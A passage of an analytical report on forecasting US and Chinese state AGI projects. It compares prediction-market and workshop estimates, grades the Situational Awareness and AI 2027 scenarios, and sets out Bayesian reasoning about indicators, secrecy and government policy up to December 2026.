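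The 34% is conditional on AIR-10 first being developed in the United States by 2035. Someone who sees a 70% chance of that should put the chance of an American state project building it by then at 0.7 × 34%, or about 24%. Neither the 34% nor the 24% includes Chinese state projects, or American ones that start but lose to a company.

### Who will build it first

Online forecasting sites are cheaper than workshops and update continuously. On Metaculus, volunteers enter probabilities or dates and the site combines them. On Manifold, people bet play money, and the price of a bet serves as the probability.

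The closest match to the workshop's question is Metaculus' *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* (2021), on whether that group will belong to a government project. In mid-2026 the forecast was 11%, about the same as in October 2025, with 97 forecasters. A companion question, on whether the group would be part of a for-profit corporation, stood at 87% with 129 forecasters. The two add up to nearly 100%, so forecasters seem to treat them as alternatives. But a company building AGI under a government contract, the workshop's second most likely form of state project, could arguably count as both.

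Forecasters have given similar answers to similar questions. In mid-2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023) gave government a 15% chance. In late 2025, the 60 traders on Manifold's *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?* gave a government or coalition of governments a 9% chance.

These figures are at most half the workshop's 34%, and well below the 28% from its professional forecasters. Differences in wording don't obviously explain the gap. The online questions cover every government, including China's, which should push their answers up. AIR-10 would probably arrive before a system that matches people at most kinds of work, leaving a government less time to get involved, which should push the workshop's answer down. The historical data can't be the main cause, since participants' estimates moved so little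 after they saw it. Most likely the two groups simply disagree, and neither has a track record on this kind of question that would show whose estimates are better.

### When a project might start

In July 2020, the Metaculus user Anthony asked *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* (2020), without naming a country. The median forecast was May 2028 around the end of 2024 (71 forecasters), November 2027 in late October 2025 (89 forecasters) and 19 February 2028 in mid-2026 (91 forecasters).

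The median has hardly moved, but the range has narrowed. Around the end of 2024, forecasters gave a 25% chance to dates after December 2038, including 18.5% to dates after 2049. By mid-2026, they gave a 25% chance to dates after July 2033. Forecasters had also given a 25% chance to dates before October 2025, but that date passed with the question still open.

Forecasters expect a Manhattan-style project in early 2028, and their median date for the first general AI system is November 2030, but the forecast chance of a government project building the first AGI is only 11%. These forecasts can all be right if most such projects would start too late or fall behind the companies. For example, if there is a 60% chance that a project starts before AGI arrives, the 11% implies that a project that starts in time would be first less than one time in five.

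Other questions set a deadline, and they differ greatly in what counts as a "yes". The easiest to satisfy is Manifold's *US or China has created a public AI "Manhattan Project"*, copied from a list by the researcher Nicholas Carlini. A single government investment of $10 billion or more in an AI project would count, even if the project were aimed at safety, as would nationalising a large lab. One trader said that $10 billion "is nothing". Manifold's *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?*, based on Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast, resolves "yes" only if the US government moves at least 200 researchers to a secure location, runs the project mainly for national security, and spends a trillion dollars on computing.

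Takeover questions also vary in what they cover. Manifold's *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies before 2030?* requires dominant managerial authority over the company or its best models. Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company or project before 2029?* (2025) covers every American developer, as does a similar market tracked by Octagon AI. Manifold's *Will a top US AI lab be nationalized by 2030?* (2023) covers only nationalisation. Manifold's *By what year will the first AI lab be nationalized in the US?* excludes labs whose relationship with the government resembles a military contractor's, although a contractor could well be running a state project.

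| Event | Deadline | Source and date | Chance | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public US or Chinese AI project of $10 billion or more | 2028 | Manifold, undated | 59% | 7 |
| US project with 200 researchers and $1 trillion of computing | Before 2029 | Manifold, December 2024 | 40% | 38 |
| US control of any US AI company or project | Before 2029 | Metaculus, autumn 2025 | 20% | 82 |
| US control of any AI company or project | Before 2030 | Octagon AI, June 2026 | 40% | Not given |
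| US control of OpenAI or its major technologies | Before 2030 | Manifold, early 2026 | 21% | 88 |
| Nationalisation of a top US lab | By 2030 | Manifold, June 2026 | 65% | 39 |

Some of these numbers are hard to reconcile. Nationalising a top lab would almost certainly mean taking control of an AI company, so it should be the less likely of the two. Yet in June 2026 nationalisation stood at 65% and control at 40%. The nationalisation market may run up to a year longer, but one extra year seems unlikely to explain a 25-point gap. The December 2024 figure of 40% for the trillion-dollar project also seems surprisingly high given its three strict conditions, although a later reading with 42 traders was 35%.

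This is partly because the markets are thin. With seven people betting play money, one enthusiast can set the price, and nobody has much reason to correct it. The Metaculus questions have more forecasters, and the forecasts there have been steadier.

Secrecy is a problem for all of them. A trader on the trillion-dollar question noted that such projects tend to be secret, so a "no" would be open to dispute. Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* resolves to "no" if the facts are still unclear a month after its deadline. Under that rule, a market on the Manhattan Project could have resolved to "no" in early 1945.

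### Few questions about the lower thresholds

Nearly all of these forecasts concern state projects or government takeovers. Some estimate whether a government will be first to build an advanced system, and others estimate when a project or takeover might happen. None of them estimates how likely Washington is to order a company to delay a release next year. The workshop's organisers even excluded a case in which the White House had the power to halt a training run, although that would have crossed the threshold of state direction.

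In *Soft Nationalization*, Cheng and Katzke (2024) think most of the change will happen in this intermediate ground. They call a new Manhattan Project unrealistic for an industry with more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of participants. They expect the US government to increase its control gradually as security concerns grow. If they are right, the probability of a state project could stay low while governments gained a large say in what companies do.

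A few questions touch on state direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a survey that asked AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model. In June 2026, a Manifold market put the probability of new domestic US restrictions on open-weight language models by the end of the year at 24%. Governments might impose either kind of restriction for reasons unrelated to a foreign rival, so even a correct forecast would not by itself show that a race was under way.

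Metaculus' *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* distinguishes "soft" from "hard" nationalisation. The forecast was 75% for the soft kind at any frontier company and 40% for the hard kind, but only two people had answered. Such forecasts are scarce partly because they are difficult to collect. Anderson-Samways and Delaney considered treating government involvement as a matter of degree, but decided it would be too hard to get numbers from people that way.

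## Dated scenarios and how they have fared

A dated scenario describes how a state project would come about, whereas panels and markets mainly give its probability. The scenario is a chain of events, each with a month or year attached and dependent on the ones before it, so readers can watch for each step and notice if it fails to happen.

A scenario with many steps is unlikely to come true in full, even if each step is plausible. If a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance that all five happen is about 33%. Each step would need a chance of about 96% for the whole scenario to reach 80%. Adding dates lowers the odds further, because a step can happen late. But the final event may be more likely than the full scenario, because a government could start a state project after a different series of events. A missed step is therefore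 evidence against the scenario's account of how the ending comes about, but it is evidence against the ending itself only to the extent that the ending depended on that step.

### From growing computing power to a government project

In *Situational Awareness*, a set of essays from June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He based this on a trend, projecting that each year labs would use roughly three times as much computing power and better algorithms would make each unit of it about three times as useful, a combined gain of about tenfold.

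The chapter on government in Situational Awareness gives dates for advances in AI and the political response to them. By 2025 or 2026, models would beat people with PhDs at raw problem-solving, and AI would bring big technology companies more than $100 billion a year. In 2026 or 2027, the mood in Washington would turn sombre, and officials would ask whether the country needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. By 2027 or 2028, AI agents would be automating software engineering and other office work, and "some form of government AGI project" would be under way, with a few hundred researchers at a secure site. An intelligence explosion would follow in 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence by 2030.

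Espionage was one likely trigger. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), Aschenbrenner predicted that American labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, so by June 2026 at the latest.

The words "some form of" will make the main prediction hard to grade. Aschenbrenner thought that, short of nationalisation, the labs might work with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, perhaps through a joint venture with the cloud companies. A joint venture that let the labs decide when to train models would arguably satisfy his wording without being a state project.

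### A government that draws closer in stages

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) covers much of the same ground month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, had written an earlier scenario in August 2021. He got many things wrong in it, but he foresaw sweeping export controls on AI chips 14 months before the US government imposed them.

The team drafted the new scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later, so they thought AGI would more likely than not arrive after 2027.

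The two main companies are fictional. OpenBrain is the leading American lab, and DeepCent is its Chinese rival. In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind, and China has only 12% of the world's AI computing power. Hawks in the Communist Party warn that the country can no longer ignore the race, and China's leader begins to nationalise AI research. At first the labs only have to share information. Over the following year their best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent, and more than 80% of new chips go to a guarded zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant.

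The American government moves later. The Pentagon quietly buys more from OpenBrain in late 2026. In February 2027 the company shows officials a model that is nearly as good at hacking as the best humans. OpenBrain does this because only the executive branch could stop it, and officials would be displeased to learn about the model some other way. Someone suggests nationalisation, but the president's advisers from the technology industry talk him out of it, and he instead adds security requirements to OpenBrain's defence contract.

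Then China steals the model. The White House responds by putting military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team, and a few months later everyone working on the models needs a security clearance. By August 2027 officials can see that AI systems are doing most of the AI research, and they fear a catastrophic loss to China. They order OpenBrain to restrict its internet connections further. They also wiretap its employees and draw up a plan to seize other companies' data centres for OpenBrain under the Defense Production Act. In effect, the government now directs the company's security, although OpenBrain still plans its own training.

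### Capabilities and spending

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), the group's review of its own scenario, put measurable progress in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario had AI scoring 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, but the best actual score was 74.5%. It also had the top American lab three to nine months ahead of the next, but the actual lead was at most two months. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

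At 0.65 times the scenario's pace, events set in January 2027, 21 months after publication, would slip to the end of that year (21 ÷ 0.65 is about 32 months), and events set in December 2027 would slip to mid-2029. The graders also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved their estimate for the whole period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

That estimate soon went out of date. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that coding agents had improved faster than they expected. Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A lab has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts only slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

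The large revision came in November, after four researchers from METR, a group that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. They estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which meant that real events were five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance.

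All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. A lab with one would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The scenario's date for this was August 2027, so after a year and a half of revisions, their forecasts are roughly the same as the original.

METR's estimate is loose, since METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) also notes that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a reason to expect slower progress. Data from OpenAI's staff show that the length of real tasks its AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* projected. Both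 findings could be right, because METR relied on well-specified tests and Naam looked at everyday work, which is messier. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, little more than a year after the scenario's date.

Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts have also held up fairly well. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), a forum post from June written with substantial help from AI, rates three of his eight predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. Investment had run ahead of his projections. Revenue had fallen behind the $100 billion he expected, with OpenAI at about $25 billion a year and Anthropic at about $20 billion as of the spring. Similar revenue is ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario,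 by a wider margin than in February, according to a reply from the *AI 2027* side on Second Thoughts.

The scorecard left the prediction of AGI by 2027 open partly because nobody had shown an AI doing research from start to finish on its own. METR's findings five months later make the prediction look stronger, although speeding up a research team is a smaller achievement than replacing it.

### Governments

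The forecasters could extend trends in computing power and test scores, as *AI 2027* often does for 2025 and 2026, but no one has a similar trend to extend for cabinet decisions. The table compares the political steps in the two scenarios with what was publicly known in early December 2026.

| Predicted step | Scenario | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key AGI breakthroughs leak to China | Situational Awareness | June 2026 | Unproven |
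| China begins to nationalise AI research | *AI 2027* | Mid-2026 | No public sign of it |
| Washington debates an AGI "Manhattan Project" | Situational Awareness | 2026 or 2027 | Proposed by a commission in 2024, not begun |
| A new model's hacking ability grips officials | *AI 2027* | February 2027 | Happened in April 2026 |
| China steals a leading model | *AI 2027* | February 2027 | Not yet due |
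| Washington orders the leading lab to tighten security | *AI 2027* | August 2027 | Not yet due |
| Some form of government AGI project | Situational Awareness | 2027 or 2028 | Not yet due, none begun |

*AI 2027* was most clearly wrong about China. Chinese labs were still separate companies, and to favour Huawei, a domestic supplier, Beijing had discouraged them from buying some of Nvidia's chips. In early 2026, traders on Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* gave nationalisation a 9% chance. The scenario's first stage, an information-sharing arrangement, could be secret, but if one site were taking four-fifths of the country's new chips, labs elsewhere would be running short.

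The scenario was about right on the size of China's lag, which was three to six months according to the June scorecard, but wrong about how Chinese leaders would respond to it. They may have seen little reason for an emergency merger when private firms were keeping up reasonably well without one.

A step predicted for mid-2026 may be late because leaders can only react to what they know. If much of the AI-driven speed-up happened inside Anthropic and became public in November, Beijing had had a month to respond. Slower technical progress is a weaker explanation. At 65% of the predicted pace, the step would not be due until about March 2027, but the November estimates put the speed-up ahead of schedule.

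*AI 2027* correctly predicted that hacking would be the AI ability that alarmed American officials, though the alarm, over Anthropic's Mythos, came ten months earlier than in the scenario. The fictional officials see a weapon and bring the lab closer to the government, whereas the real ones worried about undefended local governments and asked Anthropic to hold back wider access. The real response was more like what forecasters at FutureSearch expected when they studied the *AI 2027* team's models before publication. They forecast a later arrival for superhuman coders than the team did, partly because they expected governments to intervene. A year later, they found many of the scenario's specific predictions uncomfortably close to reality.

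One part of Aschenbrenner's reasoning about governments has weakened. He wrote that security alone was, in some sense, enough to require a government project. He expected open models to fade and the leading labs' secrets to become a lasting American advantage, provided the government protected them. The June scorecard marks this prediction as wrong because two open models, DeepSeek's V4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max, were only months behind. If a rival can download something nearly as good, guarding the best model preserves a lead of only a few months, so a project whose main purpose is secrecy is harder to justify.

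A commenter on the scorecard replied that open models were still too far behind to make an arms race less urgent. *AI 2027* shows how that could be true. In its scenario, China is only two months behind by August 2027, but AI is speeding up American research 25-fold and Chinese research only tenfold, so the gap is likely to widen. A lag of a few months could therefore be tolerable in 2026 but frightening a year later. Officials who believed this would still want to lock down the labs, despite the success of open models so far.

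None of this refutes the prediction of a government project by 2027 or 2028, which has up to two years left. That prediction always depended on officials becoming convinced late and then acting fast. The technical part of it looked more likely in December 2026 than in February. The evidence for the political part was mostly one episode of alarm, which led Washington to ask for restraint.

### From forecasting governments to advising them

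The AI Futures Project's updates revise its dates for AI milestones. Its 2026 work on governments consisted largely of proposals. It published a plan called *AI 2040: Plan A* in July and tentative ideas for American regulation in August, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September. In November the project added a proposal to slow frontier AI development by reallocating computing power.

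In the 2025 scenario, Chinese overtures on arms control fail. Lifland and colleagues now call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They still fear theft, and think that if a lab soon trained a superhuman AI researcher, China could probably steal the training method and perhaps the model too. Their forecast dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so they apply if governments and labs ignore the group's advice.

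Other advisers avoid relying on a date. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States prepare for AGI whatever course it takes. Writing for RAND, a research organisation that advises the American government, they want the country to make its AI industry more resilient, develop counters to rivals' AI-enabled forces, avoid a strategic disaster along the way, and keep as many long-term options open as possible. They aim neither to win a race nor to slow progress. Mazarr and Agachi (2025) took a similar approach in an earlier RAND paper, *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*. They compared six model strategies and identified "no-regret steps" as the basis for a fuller one.

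The record of the two scenarios supports this caution. The AI Futures Project extended its 2027 timetable into 2030, then reinstated much of the original within ten months. A government that had planned around either estimate would have had to start again. Mowshowitz likewise argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when events come later.

Aschenbrenner would reply that preparation takes time. He argued that if a government project is coming anyway, it is better to start early, because securing the labs and building a working organisation would take a couple of years. The RAND approach answers part of this objection, since better security is useful whenever AGI arrives. It helps less with power plants and guarded data centres, which a government would have to start building before knowing whether it needed them.

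## Which signs should move a forecast, and by how much

A government that does not want to commit to a date can instead watch for indicators, which are observable events that should raise or lower the estimated chance that a threshold has been or will be crossed. Nearly everything a government does about AI looks like an indicator to someone who already expects a race, so it helps to decide in advance which events would distinguish a race from ordinary policy.

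### What makes a good indicator

A good indicator is much more likely to appear if the shift is happening than if it isn't. In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, the CIA analyst Jack Zlotnick gives the example of a foreign army moving troops to a border. If an analyst thinks the move is twice as likely when war is imminent as when it isn't, its "likelihood ratio" is 2. To get that number, the analyst has to estimate how likely the troop movement would be if war were coming, and then how likely it would be if war weren't coming. The second estimate is easy to skip. For example, a president about to start a state project would probably boast about the country's AI, but so would one who only wanted to attract investors.

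Forecasters can guard against this by preparing before the news arrives. *Indicators or Signposts of Change* outlines a technique in which analysts list the events they would expect under each hypothesis, then track which of those events happen. An event that appears on every list is hardly worth tracking, because it doesn't help tell the hypotheses apart.

An indicator should also cost the government something, because a government that isn't serious will avoid the expense. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that mobilising troops in a crisis is expensive and leaves a country better placed to fight. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sorts such costs into four kinds. One is the penalty leaders face if they break a public promise. The others are sunk from the start, spread over later years, or paid up front but recoverable. CSET mostly studies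 how governments reassure each other, but the same distinctions apply to a government preparing to race. A power station for an AI campus is a weaker sign than its price suggests, because the government could sell the electricity to someone else if it dropped the plan.

Finally, the sign should come early, and outsiders should be able to see it. These two tests often conflict with the first two. Everyone hears a speech, but it commits a government to little. A law that funds a state project is hard to misread, but it comes after the government has decided. The most useful signs tend to be preparations that take months and are expensive to reverse. An intelligence specialist interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) said that analysts can track the largest data centres through commercial satellite images and announcements of chip purchases.

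### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a state project by a given date at 30%, or odds of 3 to 7. By Bayes' theorem, the odds after new evidence are the old odds multiplied by the evidence's likelihood ratio.

The president then gives a speech about winning the AI race. The forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance of such a speech if a project is coming and a 50% chance if it isn't, so the ratio is 1.2. The odds become 3.6 to 7, and the chance of a project rises to about 34%.

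Suppose that, instead of the speech, the legislature votes a huge sum for government AI computing. If the chance of such a vote is 40% when a project is coming and 10% when one isn't, the ratio is 4. The odds of a project become 12 to 7, and its chance rises to about 63%.

A missing sign is also evidence. If the budget passes without the money, the likelihood ratio is 60% to 90%, or two-thirds, and the forecast should fall from 30% to about 22%.

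People tend to revise their forecasts too little when they see new evidence. A CIA article describes an exercise in which test subjects shifted their odds less than Bayes' theorem justified, and experimenters at the University of Michigan found similar caution when they asked people to judge whether a war was coming. Some caution is reasonable with AI, because nobody has a record of state AI projects from which to measure the likelihood ratios. A forecaster can at least try several ratios. If the appropriation were only twice as likely with a project coming as without one, the estimate would rise to 46% instead of 63%.

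### Signs that share a cause

Multiplying the ratios of several signs works only if each sign adds new information. Suppose a company shows officials an alarming model at a briefing. Within a month, the president gives a speech, a committee holds hearings, the defence ministry asks for more money and a newspaper reports talk of a Manhattan Project. Each of these, taken alone, is twice as likely if a state project is coming as if one isn't. Multiplying all four gives a ratio of 16 and raises the estimate from 30% to 87%. But if the briefing caused all four, and would have done so whether or not a project followed, the last three add nothing once the forecaster has counted the first, and the estimate should be 46%.

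The truth will usually lie in between. For each new sign, the forecaster should ask how much more likely it is if a project is coming than if one isn't, given the signs already seen. If the budget request is still 1.3 times as likely with a project coming, given the speech, the estimate rises from 46% to 53%.

Zlotnick describes a related difficulty near the climax of a crisis. A large country threatens a small neighbour, puts its forces on alert and then moves troops to the border. The troop movement is weak evidence of an invasion, though it looks strong in hindsight, because the threats have already ruled out a quiet outcome. The remaining alternative is heavy pressure without an invasion, and troop movements are almost as likely in that case, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1.

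Forecasts about AI have the same problem when "no state project" covers everything from a hands-off government to one that dictates release dates. An order to vet a lab's staff is far more likely under a state project than under a hands-off government. But if earlier events have already ruled out a hands-off government, the remaining alternative is state direction. The order is nearly as likely under state direction as under a state project, so it is only weak evidence of a state project. Giving each threshold of state involvement its own probability avoids this problem.

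Evidence also becomes less reliable with age. In the summer of 1962, Soviet leaders gave public assurances that their military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. Zlotnick notes that even an analyst who trusted them could not treat this as a permanent promise, because governments change their minds. Patell and Guest add that the people in charge also change, and that the prospect of overwhelming power might make a government more aggressive. A speech by a president who has since left office should therefore count for less each month.

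Some events influence a government's plans without revealing them. In 1962 President Kennedy repeatedly warned Moscow against putting missiles in Cuba, hoping to make missiles less likely. An analyst who raised the odds of missiles, reasoning that such warnings were more likely if missiles were on the way, would overlook the effect Kennedy intended. American chip controls pose the same problem for anyone forecasting a Chinese state project, because they may provoke one or deprive it of chips. For such cases, Zlotnick advises imagining even odds before the event and judging directly what the odds would be after it.

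### Signs at each threshold

The table sorts possible signs by threshold and gives an innocent explanation for each. The last column is a rough judgement of how much each sign should raise the estimated chance of a state project. A "weak" sign is less than 1.5 times as likely to appear if a project is coming as if none is, a "moderate" sign is 1.5 to 3 times as likely, and a "strong" sign is more than 3 times as likely.

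| Threshold | Sign | Innocent explanation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared rivalry | Leaders' speeches about beating a rival | They want votes or support for a budget | Weak |
| Declared rivalry | A national AI strategy that names a rival | Ministries use the rival to win attention for economic policy | Weak |
| Support and denial | Subsidies for labs, chips or electricity | The government wants jobs and investment | Weak |
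| Support and denial | Controls on chip exports | Officials want to keep chips out of weapons laboratories | Weak |
| Support and denial | Travel limits on researchers | Officials fear losing trade secrets or skilled workers | Moderate |
| State direction | Compulsory testing of models | Regulators want to protect the public | Weak |
| State direction | Government control of releases | Officials fear that criminals will misuse a model | Moderate |
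| State direction | Equity stakes in labs | The treasury wants a share of the profits, or is rescuing a company | Weak |
| State direction | Emergency production powers used for AI | Power equipment is scarce | Moderate |
| State project | A single, heavily funded programme | The money is for university research or safety work | Strong |
| State project | Classified training sites | Spy agencies need somewhere to adapt models to secret data | Strong |
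| State project | Leading researchers stop publishing | Companies are guarding commercial secrets | Weak, unless many stop at once |

Several of the weak signs are enough to show that a lower threshold has been crossed, but they are little evidence of a state project. A government can subsidise its labs and cut off a rival's chip supply for years without wanting to run a lab.

The details of a sign often show whether the innocent explanation is the right one. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) describes how regulation might tighten in steps. At first companies would only have to give the government information, by notifying it of large training runs, reporting their big data centres and sharing their safety tests. Later they might need approval before training, as rocket companies do before a launch, and permission before release. These later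 steps would give the government a veto, which is state direction. A veto need not mean a race, but it looks more like part of one if officials waive safety tests for a favoured lab, or approve sales at home while forbidding them to a rival's allies.

State funding and official attention are also ambiguous signs. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) describes a state-backed institute for general AI, founded in Beijing in 2020, as a flagship of China's pursuit of AGI. Supporting a public institute alongside private labs is ordinary research funding, unless the institute also starts to absorb the labs' staff and chips. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents a debate about meetings between China's leaders and the founder of DeepSeek. The believer sees the meetings as serious state recognition, while the sceptic replies that the leaders were showing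 private business that the crackdown on technology companies was over, which does not mean Beijing will pay for AGI. We would expect the meetings under either reading, so they are weak evidence for both.

Indirect signs have even more possible innocent explanations. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, expect waiting times for Chinese-made generators and transformers to "lengthen mysteriously" as China diverts this equipment to its own data centres, according to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. But a worldwide boom in data centres would lengthen the waiting times too. A forecaster would learn more if the delays affected only American customers of Chinese suppliers.

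Even when forecasters know that a contract or product launch is purely commercial, they should consider how a rival government will see it, because it can still provoke that government. When DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power, according to research cited by Patell and Guest.

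### Silence as a sign

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov searched scientific journals for work on nuclear fission. According to the Linda Hall Library, he found that nobody in England, the United States or Germany had published on it for two years. He concluded that these countries must be working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. He had already failed to persuade his colleagues and government officials, according to a review in The New York Review of Books.

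Flerov was right about the Americans and the British, but the silence he noticed could have had other causes. Soviet nuclear research had stopped in 1941 because most of the physicists were doing war work, and foreign physicists might have been equally busy. The silence also began well before the full-scale American effort of December 1941. Since 1939, Leo Szilard had been urging colleagues to withhold their fission results, so a gap in publications in 1940 might have reflected the scientists' own caution rather than a state project.

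Stalin also had evidence from outside the journals. Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies* recounts that Soviet intelligence reported large British and American atomic efforts shortly after Germany invaded in June 1941. According to an archive's summary of a letter by Igor Kurchatov, the Soviet project's scientific director, both scientists and spies prodded Stalin to start a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943. The two kinds of evidence had reached Moscow by separate routes, so combining them made more sense than counting four reactions to a single briefing as separate evidence.

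Silence from AI companies is weaker evidence, because they have commercial reasons for it. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* notes that OpenAI published detailed information on GPT-3's design, training and data in 2020, and that Google published comparable research in 2022, but that American companies have since abandoned this norm of openness. If leading researchers now stop publishing, the most likely reason is that their employer told them to. The evidence would be stronger if university researchers, who have fewer trade secrets to protect, stopped publishing at the same time, or if well-known people left several rival companies without naming a new employer.

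### What a secret project could hide

A secret project would produce few public signs, which is the main weakness of any list of them. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes how the government separated working groups, housed scientists and their families, and monitored their communication with the outside world at Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that designed the atomic bomb.

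A lack of signs should lower a forecast less if the project would be secret. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that over a year an open project would have a 90% chance of producing a clear sign, a secret one would have a 20% chance, and there would be a 5% chance of a false alarm if no project existed. After a year without signs, a forecaster who started at 30% should drop to about 4% if they assume any project would be open, but only to 27% if they assume it would be secret. If they think the two kinds are equally likely, they should drop to 17%, and about 15 of those 17 percentage points are the chance of a secret project.

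A lack of signs should never raise the estimate. Joe Webster, in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, suggests that a military command complex may conceal an AGI data centre. He found no public evidence of large-scale computing there and adds, correctly, that a covert programme would hide it. But there would also be no such evidence if the complex had no data centre.

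Large sites are hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites can reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, which is enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A site a tenth that size can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket. These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think a fuller search would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for, which puts a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster.

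A hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents may be too small to lead the field. Belfield projects that a frontier training run in 2030 could use tens of millions of H100-equivalents and as much electricity as a city of a million people, so the hidden site would need far more efficient methods to compete.

But a government could secretly take over the decisions at a company's existing data centre, and the satellite pictures would not change. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), also note that the abilities of a model used only internally are harder to monitor than those of a released one. To detect a secret takeover, outsiders would have to rely on human sources. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) covers ways intelligence agencies might search for covert projects, including financial records of hiring and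 chip rentals, interviews with researchers, and safe channels for whistleblowers. Few of these methods are open to ordinary forecasters, who may have to wait for a leak.

We cannot learn from history how often such secrecy works, because the public would not know about activities that states had kept secret well enough, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) acknowledges of nuclear weapons. New leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors hid, which gives some reason to think few such activities stay secret, but they may do so years after a forecast has been marked wrong. A forecaster who thinks a secret project is possible should therefore keep some probability on it even after a long run of uneventful news.

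## What the United States and China had done by December 2026

By early December 2026, both governments had publicly described frontier AI as a contest with the other. The United States was helping its labs and restricting China's access to chips. China's government had for years had binding authority over what its companies released, mostly for reasons unrelated to the United States. There was no public sign of a state project in either country.

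| Threshold | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Declared rivalry | Crossed by July 2025 | Crossed by September 2026, arguably in 2017 |
| Support and denial | Crossed by July 2025 | Strong support, little denial |
| State direction | Not crossed | Crossed years ago, largely for political control |
| State project | No public sign | No public sign for AI models |

### The United States

An American declaration of rivalry can reasonably be dated to July 2025 at the latest, when the Action Plan opened by placing the country in a race for global dominance. Trump repeated the idea that November in the executive order that launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI. In the order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, he described America as "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI and compared the effort required to the Manhattan Project.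 Officials were blunter by June 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" in AI. Two days later, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee cast America as the superhero and China as the supervillain (Quaggin, 2026, *US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest*).

The Genesis Mission, which has been compared to the Manhattan Project, has some features of a state project. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025), the energy secretary is to combine the national laboratories, their supercomputers and federal scientific data into a single system for AI-assisted experiments. The government would run that system and decide what it worked on. But its purpose is scientific discovery, and companies still train the frontier models themselves. A single national programme is strong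 evidence of a coming state project only if it is heavily funded, and an executive order can't supply that funding because Congress controls the money.

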